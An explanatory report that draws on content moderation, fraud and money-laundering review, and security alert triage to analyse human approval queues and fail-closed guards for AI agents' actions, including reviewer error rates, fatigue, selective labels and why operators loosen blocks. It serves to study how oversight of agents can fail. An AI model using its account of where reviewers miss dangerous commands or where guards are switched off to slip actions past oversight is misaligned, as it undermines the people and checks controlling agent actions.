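- Meta's "automation overturn rate" is the share of automated actions that it later reversed. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook posts it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Every language was above 4.1%, presumably because the combined figure includes other things, such as fake accounts.
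- Google Maps had people check a random sample of contributions and treated their answers as the truth. The software agreed with them 88% of the time (95% confidence interval 81% to 92%).
- Social Media Today quotes TikTok's statement that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct" in the second half of 2025. This matches the precision in the table, so it leaves out the violations that the software missed.

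The random sample is the best of these sources for an error rate, because reversals depend on somebody complaining. Facebook restored about 786,000 posts after appeals in the first half of 2025, or 3.3% of the posts it removed. If Meta's global estimate that up to a tenth of removals are wrong also holds for the EU, appeals may fix only about a third of the mistakes. Hardly anyone appeals on behalf of the people harmed by a post that stayed up, although those who reported it can ask for another review.

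Appeals often succeed. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the DSA took effect, according to the European Commission. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, also by the Commission's count. Meta's report lists 295 reversals among 491 Facebook decisions. People choose which decisions to dispute, so these rates can't be applied to ordinary removals.

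YouTube measures misses by having people check the videos in a sample of video views. In the second quarter of 2025, 0.14% to 0.15% of views were of videos that broke the rules. An operator of agents could measure misses in the same way by having people check a sample of allowed actions, if the sample were large enough.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and let software remove videos that a person would normally have checked first. YouTube published the results that August in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*:

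| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Uploaders appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but twice as many of their appeals succeeded. YouTube began bringing reviewers back in September, and removals in the third quarter fell to about 7.9 million.

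This is the most direct evidence here that reviewers in a staffed queue are useful, since far more mistakes got through without them. But when YouTube took the reviewers away, it also chose to remove too much rather than too little in sensitive areas such as child safety, and it put extra staff on appeals, which by itself would have raised the number of reinstatements. People's viewing and uploading habits also changed during the lockdowns.

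For a fail-closed guard, the combination is more informative than a clean experiment would have been, because YouTube denied many of the doubtful cases when nobody was available to answer, as a guard does when requests time out. As a result, YouTube reinstated about 120,000 additional videos in three months. The number of wrongly removed videos whose owners never appealed is unknown, as is the number of harmful videos that the reviewers would have let through.

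### A second review that ran late

Cross-check is a Meta programme that gives some posts an extra human review before Meta removes them. It originally protected listed users such as politicians, celebrities and business partners from mistaken removals. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, examined the programme in a December 2022 opinion.

Meta told the Board that it took more than five days on average to decide on posts from users on these lists, and a backlog in the programme sometimes delayed decisions further. The posts stayed up in the meantime, even though a first assessment had found that they broke the rules. Posts tend to get most of their views early, so a careful decision after five days may prevent very little harm.

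The Board recommended hiding the most severe violations until the second review, so the queue would fail closed for those cases and stay fail-open for the rest. An operator who adds a second review for an agent's risky actions must also choose whether to block or allow them while they wait, and having too few reviewers makes either option worse.

Meta has since looked for ways to cover more users. According to its *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, it consulted the Board in March 2025 and then invested further in another system of repeated review, while leaving highly sensitive posts to its most specialised reviewers. Reserving specialists for a narrow set of cases seems sensible, as long as their small queue has enough spare capacity.

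### How accurate are the moderators themselves?

There is little measured evidence on this. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that its review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. That error rate isn't comparable to the much higher rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands (86.4%), because it covers all decisions, including easy ones. A moderator could miss most of a rare kind of violation and still be right 90% of the time.

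Reviewers' standards also change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) showed the estimated share of Instagram views containing adult nudity rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected how they labelled the sample. The estimate therefore rose by about half without any known change in what people posted. Similarly, a guard graded against human labels may appear to improve just because the graders' instructions changed.

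Most of what is known about time pressure and quotas comes from testimony. In *The Trauma Floor* (2019), the journalist Casey Newton described a contractor's site in Phoenix where Facebook moderators reviewed up to 400 items a day, spending less than 30 seconds on each. Facebook's accuracy target was 95%, and the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. Those scores measured agreement with an auditor, and moderators told Newton that they argued with auditors to protect their scores. The account is believable, but it describes one site and can't show whether slower reviewing would have produced fewer mistakes.

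Moderators' distress is better documented than its effect on their decisions. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Google limits daily exposure to disturbing material and lets reviewers view images in greyscale. Its researchers found in 2019 that greyscale reduced the emotional impact. People who approve shell commands don't face this kind of strain, so boredom is probably the bigger risk for them.

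The DSA requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated systems, but for moderators it requires them to report headcount, qualifications, languages and training. The reports can therefore show that a staffed queue can return answers within hours while software decides most cases, but not how often tired moderators are wrong or whether the error rate rises when the queue is long.

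## What does fraud and money-laundering review show?

Merchants screening for fraud and banks screening for money laundering both keep large queues of cases for people to decide. A merchant can check some of these decisions later, because when it accepts a fraudulent order, the real cardholder usually disputes the charge. A bank usually never learns whether it was right to report a customer.

### Accept, decline or review

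Screening software at an online shop accepts an order, declines it, or holds it for manual review, much as a guard allows, denies or escalates an action. The shop can keep the goods until someone decides, so the queue fails closed, unlike most content moderation queues.

The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) is based on a late-2025 survey of 1,278 people who manage payments or fraud for merchants. The council is a trade association, and two Visa businesses that sell fraud tools, Visa Acceptance Solutions and Verifi, co-sponsored the survey.

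| | All merchants | Large merchants outside the council | Council members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders reviewed by hand | 21% | 22% | 8% |
| Hand-reviewed orders then declined | 18% | 17% | 22% |
| Orders rejected on suspicion of fraud | 5.2% | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| Accepted orders that turned out to be fraudulent | 3.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |

Reviewers therefore accept about 82% of the orders they see. If the averages can be multiplied, reviewers reject about 3.8% of all orders, which is nearly three-quarters of the orders merchants reject. Fraud reviewers reject cases far more often than Claude Code users, who approve 97% of prompts, so the reviewers have more reason to expect the next case to be bad.

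The share of orders reviewed by hand has fallen since 2024, when it was 25%. Council members review the fewest and report the least fraud, but this doesn't show that reviewing less is safer. Only about 60 members answered the fraud questions. Members also screen 83% of orders with software, compared with 52% at other large merchants, and more of them sell digital goods.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) puts a manual investigation at anywhere from minutes to days, a range too wide to give a useful average. If each review took five minutes, a shop with 10,000 orders a day would need 175 hours of review daily at the average rate and 67 at the council members' rate. Labour is a growing concern, since 29% of fraud managers now name low operating costs as their top priority, up from 10% in 2024.

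The figures for wrongly declined orders are much less reliable. In the Merchant Risk Council survey, 65% of respondents put their false-positive rate between 2% and 10% of orders, 16% put it lower and 13% higher. But a merchant that rejects 5.2% of its orders can't wrongly reject 10% of its orders. Some respondents may have reported false positives as a share of rejected orders instead of all orders, and many were probably guessing.

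### What a chargeback reveals

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank can take the money back from the merchant (a chargeback). The merchant typically learns of fraud days or weeks after the order. It can then look up which reviewer or rule accepted the order and calculate a fraud rate for each.

At the survey's average fraud rate, a reviewer who accepts 100 orders a day would let through about 17 fraudulent ones in a five-day week. Most should eventually come to light, which provides a lot of evidence about the reviewer's decisions. Anthropic had to plant dangerous commands to get comparable evidence about its testers.

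Chargebacks are an imperfect record, though. Some customers dispute purchases they did make, a practice called first-party misuse. Merchants attribute 17% of fraudulent disputes to it and put the average cost of resolving one at $82. They win only about 17% of disputes with a fraud code, so a chargeback can count against a reviewer who was right to accept the order.

### What a declined order conceals

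A declined order never produces a chargeback, so the merchant can't tell whether it stopped a thief or turned away a customer. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in machine learning. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test only to some patients.

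*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) explains how a fraud model's mistakes can corrupt the next model. If the operator records every blocked account as fraud, the false alarms are mislabeled, and the next model learns from those labels. The mistakes are then hard to see, because a new model that repeats an old mistake appears to be correct.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data, shows how misleading past decisions can be. In the first half of the year, the risk engine at its simulated delivery company warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, 199 of whom were thieves. Of the 456 it left active, 254 were also thieves. The engine's deactivations were almost always right, but they covered only 44% of the thieves it had warned.

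OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used this history and thefts that staff had confirmed to train models for finding thieves. The models scored 0.932 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. That score measures agreement with the historical labels, so it is weak evidence of how well the models would find thieves the company had missed. Because the prompt had recommended these labels, the case is better evidence about the data than about the agent's judgement.

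One solution is a control group. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* describes merchants that always approve a certain percentage of transactions, which gives them unbiased labels but lets some fraud through. Suppose a shop would normally reject 5,200 of 100,000 orders but accepts a random 2% of those 5,200, or 104 orders. If half of the 104 are fraudulent at $100 each, the shop loses $5,200 and learns that roughly 40% to 60% of its rejections are mistakes.

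Reweighting the accepted orders to resemble the declined ones is cheaper, but it often fails. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that it can fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. If reviewers always decline orders with a certain combination of features, there are no accepted examples to reweight. They propose using experts' consistent decisions to fill in missing labels. That seems reasonable if the experts are good, but it would also preserve any mistake they all make.

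### How many money-laundering alerts lead to a report?

Banks run a similar process on their customers' transactions. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes how rules or models generate an alert, and an analyst then finds a benign explanation, keeps watching the customer, or opens a case for investigation. After investigating, the bank either drops the matter or reports it to a national financial intelligence unit. In the United States this is FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, which received 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024 (FinCEN, 2025).

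That official count doesn't include alerts. The largest count of alerts here is old and comes from a bank lobby, the Bank Policy Institute. Its *Getting to Effectiveness* reports that 19 members reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, about one for every 25 alerts (4%). The share of alerts that contributed to a report may be higher, because several alerts can feed into one report. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, a vendor's blog post, cites a 2025 estimate of 2% to 4% from the research firm Everest Group.

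According to a survey by the market-research firm Liminal, *The state of AML compliance in 2026* (2026), only a quarter of banks have false-positive rates above 40%. This is hard to reconcile with a 4% yield unless the banks count an alert as justified whenever it was worth reviewing.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on one month's deployment of a system that looks for money mules, people who pass stolen money through their accounts. The system sent three analysts a few hundred alerts a month, and its yield rose from 61% to over 89%. So low yields aren't inevitable when the target is narrow. But yield doesn't measure how many mules the system missed. The system also wrote narratives explaining why each account was suspicious, which may have influenced the analysts.

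Estimates of the hours each report takes differ by a factor of ten, mostly because they count different things. FinCEN assumes 1.98 hours, while a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group, found 21.41, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* (2024), a summary of a letter from five trade groups. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) surveyed 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets and divided the yearly hours of all staff who work on these reports by the number of reports, so its figure includes time spent on alerts that led to no report. FinCEN's figure leaves out the time spent reviewing alerts and turning them into cases, an omission that the Bank Policy Institute (2024) and its co-signatories objected to.

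At 25 alerts per report, 21.41 hours comes to about 51 minutes per alert, including the time to write the report. That roughly agrees with Liminal's survey, in which 53% of respondents said an alert takes an hour or more. The 19 banks in the older survey spent about $2.4 billion on compliance, or $150 per alert, although that budget also paid for customer checks and other reports.

The money has usually moved by the time an analyst opens the alert, so a longer wait in the queue does not stop the transaction. But it can delay reporting. The Danish FSA, Denmark's financial regulator, warned one bank that it risked reporting suspicions late because it took too long to start reviewing its alerts.

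### Reports without verdicts

*Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) points out that money laundering can stay hidden longer than card fraud because it has no direct victim to complain. The American Bankers Association also says that a bank typically "hears nothing more" after filing a report.

The available follow-up data don't show whether reported customers were guilty, because authorities may follow up on an innocent customer or fail to follow up on a guilty one. In the 2017 survey, banks that recorded inquiries said law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports. Combined with the 4% alert yield, that means law enforcement followed up on about one alert in 600. In Denmark, the authorities passed a quarter of reports to police in 2019, according to Skydsgaard, a Reuters journalist.

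More favourable statistics don't show what share of filings helped a case. The ABA Banking Journal reports that over 87% of the cases US tax investigators recommended for prosecution had a related filing from a financial institution. The filings counted include currency transaction reports, which banks must submit for cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they suspect anything. Banks file 20.5 million of these a year. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the reporting regime, says FinCEN's headline figure of 90% effectiveness is just the share of surveyed officials who said they valued the data.

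Without verdicts, a bank can only check one judgement against another. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that tested closing its lowest-scoring alerts automatically and had a dedicated team review them. Such a review can catch cases where the model and the team disagree, but not mistakes they both make.

The missing outcomes also make policy changes hard to judge. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting institutions concentrate on higher-risk activity. In October, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a continuing debate over whether this would make supervision smarter or weaker. Comparing the number of reports before and after the change wouldn't settle that debate.

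### Assigning cases under a capacity limit

Where past decisions do have known outcomes, an operator can use them to choose who should review which case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, called DeCCaF ("deferral under cost and capacity constraints").

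DeCCaF learns from past cases. For each case, it needs its features, the true answer, the cost of a mistake, and only one reviewer's decision. Earlier methods generally assumed that every reviewer had judged every training case, which no real team would do. DeCCaF trains one model to estimate whether a case is fraudulent and another to estimate how likely each reviewer is to judge it correctly. Training gives more weight to costly mistakes.

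The system then assigns a whole batch of cases at once. Let $q_{i,a}$ be the estimated chance of a correct decision if case $i$ gets option $a$, where the options are automatic acceptance, automatic rejection, or one of the reviewers. Let $A_{i,a}$ be 1 if the system chooses that option and 0 otherwise. It solves

$$\max_A \sum_i \sum_a q_{i,a}A_{i,a} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a A_{i,a}=1 \ \text{ for every case } i, \qquad \sum_i A_{i,j}=H_j \ \text{ for every reviewer } j$$

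where $H_j$ is the number of cases reviewer $j$ can take in that batch. The best reviewer can't take every case, so the system gives them the ones where their advantage is largest. Operators can change $H_j$ each day without retraining the models, for example when someone is on leave.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones, with nine simulated analysts. An alert model first flagged either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications, along with the fraud it detected. The simulated analysts and the classifier then shared the alerts about equally. The table gives the average cost of mistakes per 100 alerts, counting each missed fraud as 1:

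| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a wrong rejection | Reject all | Classifier only | Random assignment | One model per reviewer | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
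| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The "one model per reviewer" method sends each case to the reviewer who looks most reliable, or to the next one if that reviewer is at capacity. Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. Compared with random assignment, the averages in the table imply a reduction of 1% to 19%. In the first row, DeCCaF had no clear advantage over either method. At that cost ratio, its estimates of which decisions reviewers would get right were worse than chance.

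The advantage over rejecting everything is partly built in, because the simulated analysts' decisions had to cost less on average than that policy. Although DeCCaF limits how many cases a reviewer receives, it does not model reviewers getting tired over the day.

DeCCaF needs the true answer for every past case, including applications that reviewers rejected. The synthetic data supplied those answers, but a real bank would have them only for the accounts it opened. The bank would probably need a control group to learn which reviewers reject too many honest applicants.

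### Does fatigue stop mattering if outcomes are known?

Turan's simulation found that escalating more actions to people can let more dangerous ones through, but Turan excludes banking fraud from the argument. Turan says fraud is "eventually verifiable", so an operator can check both the person and the model against the truth and use whichever predicts better.

Knowing which orders turned out to be fraudulent does make reviewer fatigue easier to measure. A merchant could compare the fraud rates among orders accepted early and late in a shift to estimate how quickly reviewers tire, whereas Turan had to assume a curve. But learning the outcomes weeks later doesn't keep reviewers from getting tired.

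Giving every case to the predictor that is better overall can also be a mistake. Suppose a reviewer follows Turan's curve, with perfect accuracy for 25 cases and then a decline to 20%, while a model always catches 70% of fraud. Over a shift of 100 cases with fraud spread evenly through it, the reviewer would catch 56%, so an operator who compared only these totals would use the model for everything. But the reviewer is better than the model for the first 39 cases. Giving the reviewer the first 40 cases and the model the other 60 would catch about 80%. This still supports limiting escalation, and data on outcomes can help the operator find the right limit.

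Verification also catches only mistaken approvals. A tired reviewer who starts declining anything doubtful will have fewer chargebacks and look more accurate, because customers who are wrongly turned away leave no record of the mistake. Money-laundering review is also a form of banking oversight, but its reviewers may never learn whether they were right, so Turan's exemption can't cover financial crime in general.

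Agents' actions vary in the same way. A colleague will probably notice a deleted branch within days, but people may never trace a leaked password to the command that exposed it. A denied command, like a declined order, has no outcome to check unless someone runs it on a copy of the system.

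## What does security alerting show?

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its analysts review cases flagged by written rules, as do the people who review a guard's uncertain actions. Nearly all of the centre's cases are harmless, whereas fraud reviewers decline almost a fifth of the orders they see. At one centre with unusually detailed public figures, analysts recorded 11 successful attacks in about four years, among more than 100 million alerts.

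### What happens to an alert

A detection rule raises an alert when, for example, a machine contacts hundreds of others within seconds. Central software gathers the alerts, and a first-line analyst either closes each one or passes it to a more senior investigator. According to *Ask Me Anything* (2017), this sorting takes up half of a first-line analyst's shift. These analysts typically have little or no authority to block anything, so someone more senior has to confirm the attack and respond.

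Sorting alerts takes local knowledge. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) describe a team that investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and learned that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. Fear of blame also affects which alerts analysts report. An engineer at a company that monitors other firms' networks said most analysts are afraid not to report an alert to the customer, so they report many doubtful ones.

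The main difference between security alerting and a fail-closed guard is that activity continues if nobody responds to an alert, whereas the guard stops an action if nobody responds to the escalation. In November 2021, an attacker broke into a database server at an American research centre at 03:42. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other machines. An analyst cut the server off at 07:11, after about 1,100 alerts about it. A fail-closed guard using the same rules would have held the scanning until someone reviewed it, but it would also have held any legitimate overnight job that matched those rules. It would not have prevented the break-in itself, because no rule fired on it.

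Many centres could block more threats automatically but choose not to. Before the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target, a newly installed tool detected the malware and could have deleted it, but Target's security staff had switched off automatic deletion. Alahmadi and colleagues say switching off such features is common, because staff who have seen many false positives don't trust the tools to act without disrupting the business.

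### One centre's alerts, sorted by cause

The database break-in comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, who studied the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its nine-person security team protects a network with over 17,000 users. The network monitoring tool produced an average of 134,738 alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020, and 24,965 a day from December 2020 to July 2022, when the centre had better-tuned rules. For the second period, Yang and colleagues worked out why the alerts had fired:

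| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Correct match on activity with a legitimate explanation | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

The 0.01% base rate depends heavily on one attack, the database break-in, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks. The other two attacks produced 13 between them, or about one in every 1.1 million alerts. If the break-in had triggered only a few alerts, the base rate would have been about a hundred times lower.

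Analysts call the 49% "benign triggers". They include scans by security firms that the centre had hired and warnings about machines whose old encryption it had decided to tolerate. In these cases the rule detected the activity correctly, but the interruption was still wasted. The same thing will happen if a guard requires approval for every deletion on a shared server and the team has already agreed to a deletion that morning. To avoid that interruption, the guard would need information about the agreement. Detecting deletions more accurately wouldn't help, because the rule already detects them perfectly.

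That kind of knowledge takes a lot of work to collect. Two of the centre's analysts went through every category of alert with the researchers, and almost a quarter of the alerts still had no clear cause. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the centre's own blocking system and never documented.

The 49% is an imperfect measure of wasted interruptions, though. It includes about 2.7 million alerts that only recorded events such as logging failures and new network addresses, and without them the share falls to roughly 30%. But Yang and colleagues counted an alert as benign only on clear evidence, so some of the unknown alerts probably belong in this group too.

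The centre also had an automatic system similar to a guard. From 2020, it blocked the source of certain alerts, and it handled 45% of them without an analyst. Its designers meant it to act only on high-confidence patterns, yet 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers. Blocking a hired scanner may do little harm, but even a cautious rule for denying an agent's actions will probably stop a lot of legitimate work if that work looks just like the harmful kind.

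### Is the false-positive rate 99%?

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, who worked at seven security centres. Five of the centres were in the UK, and five monitored other organisations' networks for a fee. The researchers reached participants through senior managers, so the sample was not random.

The number in the title comes from one lead analyst, who said that 99% of the alarms the team generated were false positives, but nobody measured this rate. One survey respondent said that one in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

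The interviews were more useful on what analysts mean by "false positive". Several used it for any alert that didn't need action. Others used it only when a rule had misfired, and treated benign triggers as a separate and larger group. One analyst's example of a benign trigger was a rule that correctly finds outdated versions of Java at a company that has many of them. The two groups are sometimes hard to tell apart. A shop that sells a "drop table" sets off an alert with every sale, because the product's name is also a database command that attackers use. The text matches the rule, but nothing resembling an attack has happened.

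The false-positive rate can depend heavily on what counts as a true alert. In the Illinois data, over 99.99% of alerts were false positives if only successful attacks count as true. If failed attempts also count, the rate is between 49% and 73%, depending on how the unknown alerts are classified. For a guard, a benign trigger counts as a false alarm.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites the interview study for "false-positive rates approaching 99%" in empirical studies. A few sentences later, it cites industry reports, one of them from a security vendor, that put the rate at 40% to 45%. These figures don't contradict each other, because they don't share a definition of a false positive.

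### Do analysts keep up?

Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) says that overloaded analysts can often investigate only a limited number of alerts. This claim is plausible, but it doesn't give the share that goes uninvestigated.

In the Illinois logs, about 13,764 alerts a day remained after automatic blocking. If all nine team members had worked eight hours every day of the year and done nothing else, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert. They can't have examined every alert individually, although an analyst can dismiss thousands of identical ones at once. The count excludes alerts from software on the machines themselves.

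Incident reports from the same centre show that detection depends on staffing. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. If a fail-closed guard's reviewers were staffed the same way, overnight requests would wait for the morning shift.

Survey evidence supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. Yang and colleagues' conference slides cite a 2021 report by the research firm Forrester in which 51% of 2,303 security staff felt that their team was overloaded. These opinions about workload can't be converted into a number of unread alerts.

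Few experiments have tested whether analysts get worse during a shift, as *Cry Wolf* (2020) points out, and their results disagree. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* cites work by McIntire and colleagues for the claim that a trained, motivated analyst can start to miss threats within 20 minutes. In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) built a simulated security console with three screens. Participants got better over time when the task was as hard as possible throughout, but got worse when the difficulty rose from its minimum to its maximum during the session.

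The first result suggests that practice can outweigh fatigue, at least over one laboratory session. The second doesn't show that people tired, because time and difficulty increased together. Neither is much evidence about the eighth hour of a real shift. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is more relevant to approval prompts than any of these findings.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure linking resignations to alert load. Alahmadi and colleagues describe exhausted analysts, some under pressure to close tickets, and burnout is a plausible reason to quit. But interviews can't show how many people leave, or separate the effect of false alarms from that of night shifts and better job offers. To measure the effect of alerts, someone would have to compare centres with similar pay and hours but different numbers of alerts.

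### Waiting until the risk adds up

Risk-based alerting is meant to shorten the queue by combining alerts. Each alert adds to a risk score for one user or machine, and an analyst gets a case only when the score passes a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account or heavy outbound traffic might be ignorable on its own, but all three on the same machine in one day could mean that malware is stealing data.

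Companies that adopted the method have reported big gains, including 80% fewer alerts, but these were anecdotes. In September 2026, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, published the first systematic test. They replaced the threshold with a ranking, so that analysts could start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. Each alert's score $R$ is a weighted average of five scores between 0 and 1. Averaged over the test data, the best weights were

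$$R = 0.12\,r_{\text{severity}} + 0.24\,r_{\text{number}} + 0.44\,r_{\text{variety}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{rarity}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{irregularity}}$$

The number score rises when a machine has many alerts within a minute, and the variety score rises when different rules fire on it within an hour. Variety has the largest weight, probably because a broken program tends to trigger the same rule repeatedly, while an attacker taking several steps triggers several rules.

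Uetz and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of alerts, choosing the weights for each set from the other seven. The average ranking score was 0.92, with chance at 0.5. Ranking by the severity that the rule's author had assigned scored 0.72. In the two sets where true alerts were rarest, an analyst who reviewed only the top 10% would have found nearly all of them:

| Test set | Alerts | True alerts | Found with the combined score | Found by severity |
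|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS Suricata | 9,186 | 44 | 43 | 28.6 |
| DEDALE Sigma | 1,819 | 51 | 50 | 7.7 |

This is a large saving, but the base-rate problem remains. In the first set, the analyst would still open about 919 alerts to find 43 true ones. If the ranking worked equally well on the Illinois alerts, only about one in 1,000 alerts in the top 10% would belong to a successful attack.

The evidence is also limited because seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users, and no analysts took part. An attacker who knows about the method could also leave long gaps between steps, although a single step often triggers several rules at once.

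A more basic problem for a guard is that the method's 0.92 depends on alerts that arrive *after* the one being scored, so the ranking comes about half an hour late. With only earlier alerts, the average score falls to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. Uetz and colleagues call that drop manageable for centres that need instant results, but it looks worse for a guard, which has to decide before the action runs. An irreversible action may also be the first suspicious thing an agent does, as with the deletion of remote branches. Adding up risk makes more sense as a supplement, like Claude Code's rule of going back to the user after three blocks in a row.

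### Can a language model do the first-line work?

An alternative is to have a model investigate every alert and send people only the ones that look real. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026). They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network and gave GPT-4.1 one alert at a time, with tools to search the surrounding logs. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack.

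The model did badly with each of five common ways of organising its reasoning. It sent analysts only 8.5% to 14.0% of the alerts, but it closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts as harmless. It did best with the simplest method, which was to make a few searches and then answer.

The transcripts suggest this happened because the model tended to treat an empty search as evidence that there was no attack, even though it might have searched for the wrong thing. One method closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches all came back empty, and 30.3% when at least one found something. Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong.

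Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among separate model calls. One gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. Another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. A third decides, and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to send it to an analyst. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took about 13 seconds.

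Only 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts reached an analyst. If that rate held for the 13,764 daily alerts in Illinois, people would see about 160 a day, and the model would cost around $1,500. The rate might not hold, because the largest harmless group in the test was successful email logins, which look much less like attacks than real benign triggers such as a hired firm's scans.

AIDA's 3.1% miss rate is also low mainly because most of the attack alerts came from scanning. Scans for directories or for weaknesses in WordPress, a website system, accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA missed 3 of those 220 and 4 of the other 5, including one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but they come from less common attack steps that a centre still needs to catch. In a second scenario, with 20 attack alerts and a wider range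 of attacks, AIDA missed one alert.

The debate between the roles probably doesn't explain the drop in misses. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first role alone caught 92.6% of attack alerts, the same share as the full system. The other roles mainly cut unnecessary referrals. The developers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, which may have given it an advantage over the general methods.

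Wei and colleagues, several of whom work for a security vendor, used records of real investigations from companies' security centres. Their system of cooperating agents had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent, and took a median of 152 seconds per alert. They give no separate figure for missed attacks, so it's impossible to tell whether the system also missed more of them. They also don't clearly define the false-positive rate.

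AIDA requires more evidence to close an alert than to send it to a person, which is close to the fail-closed principle because closing an alert lets the activity continue. It made 4.8 searches on average before closing an alert and 2.3 before sending one to a person. But if the evidence is still incomplete after three rounds, AIDA has to pick a verdict, whereas a fail-closed version would send the alert to an analyst. AIDA never reached that limit in the main test, because GPT-4.1 reached a verdict in the first round every time.

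## Why do operators loosen the blocks?

A guard that blocks a harmless action immediately inconveniences someone, usually a person who can change its settings. A developer who spends ten seconds on each of 100 prompts a day loses about 17 minutes, and can stop the prompts by changing one line in a settings file. Harm from an action the guard should have blocked is rare, may come much later and often falls on somebody else.

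The cost rule for escalation shows how much it matters who pays. Suppose the person who sets the guard pays the full cost of each review, $c$, but bears only a share $s$ of the loss $L$ from a harmful action. With $m$ again as the reviewer's miss rate, that person prefers asking to allowing only when the chance of harm $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{(1-m)\,s\,L}$$

With the earlier invented costs ($2 for a review and $10,000 for a harmful action) and a reviewer who misses 10% of harmful actions, a review is worthwhile for someone who bears the whole loss if the chance of harm is above 0.02%. For someone who bears a hundredth of the loss, the cut-off is 2.2%. The average flagged action in the earlier example had a 0.94% chance of being harmful, so this person would let it run without review, even though a review would be worthwhile for the organisation as a whole.

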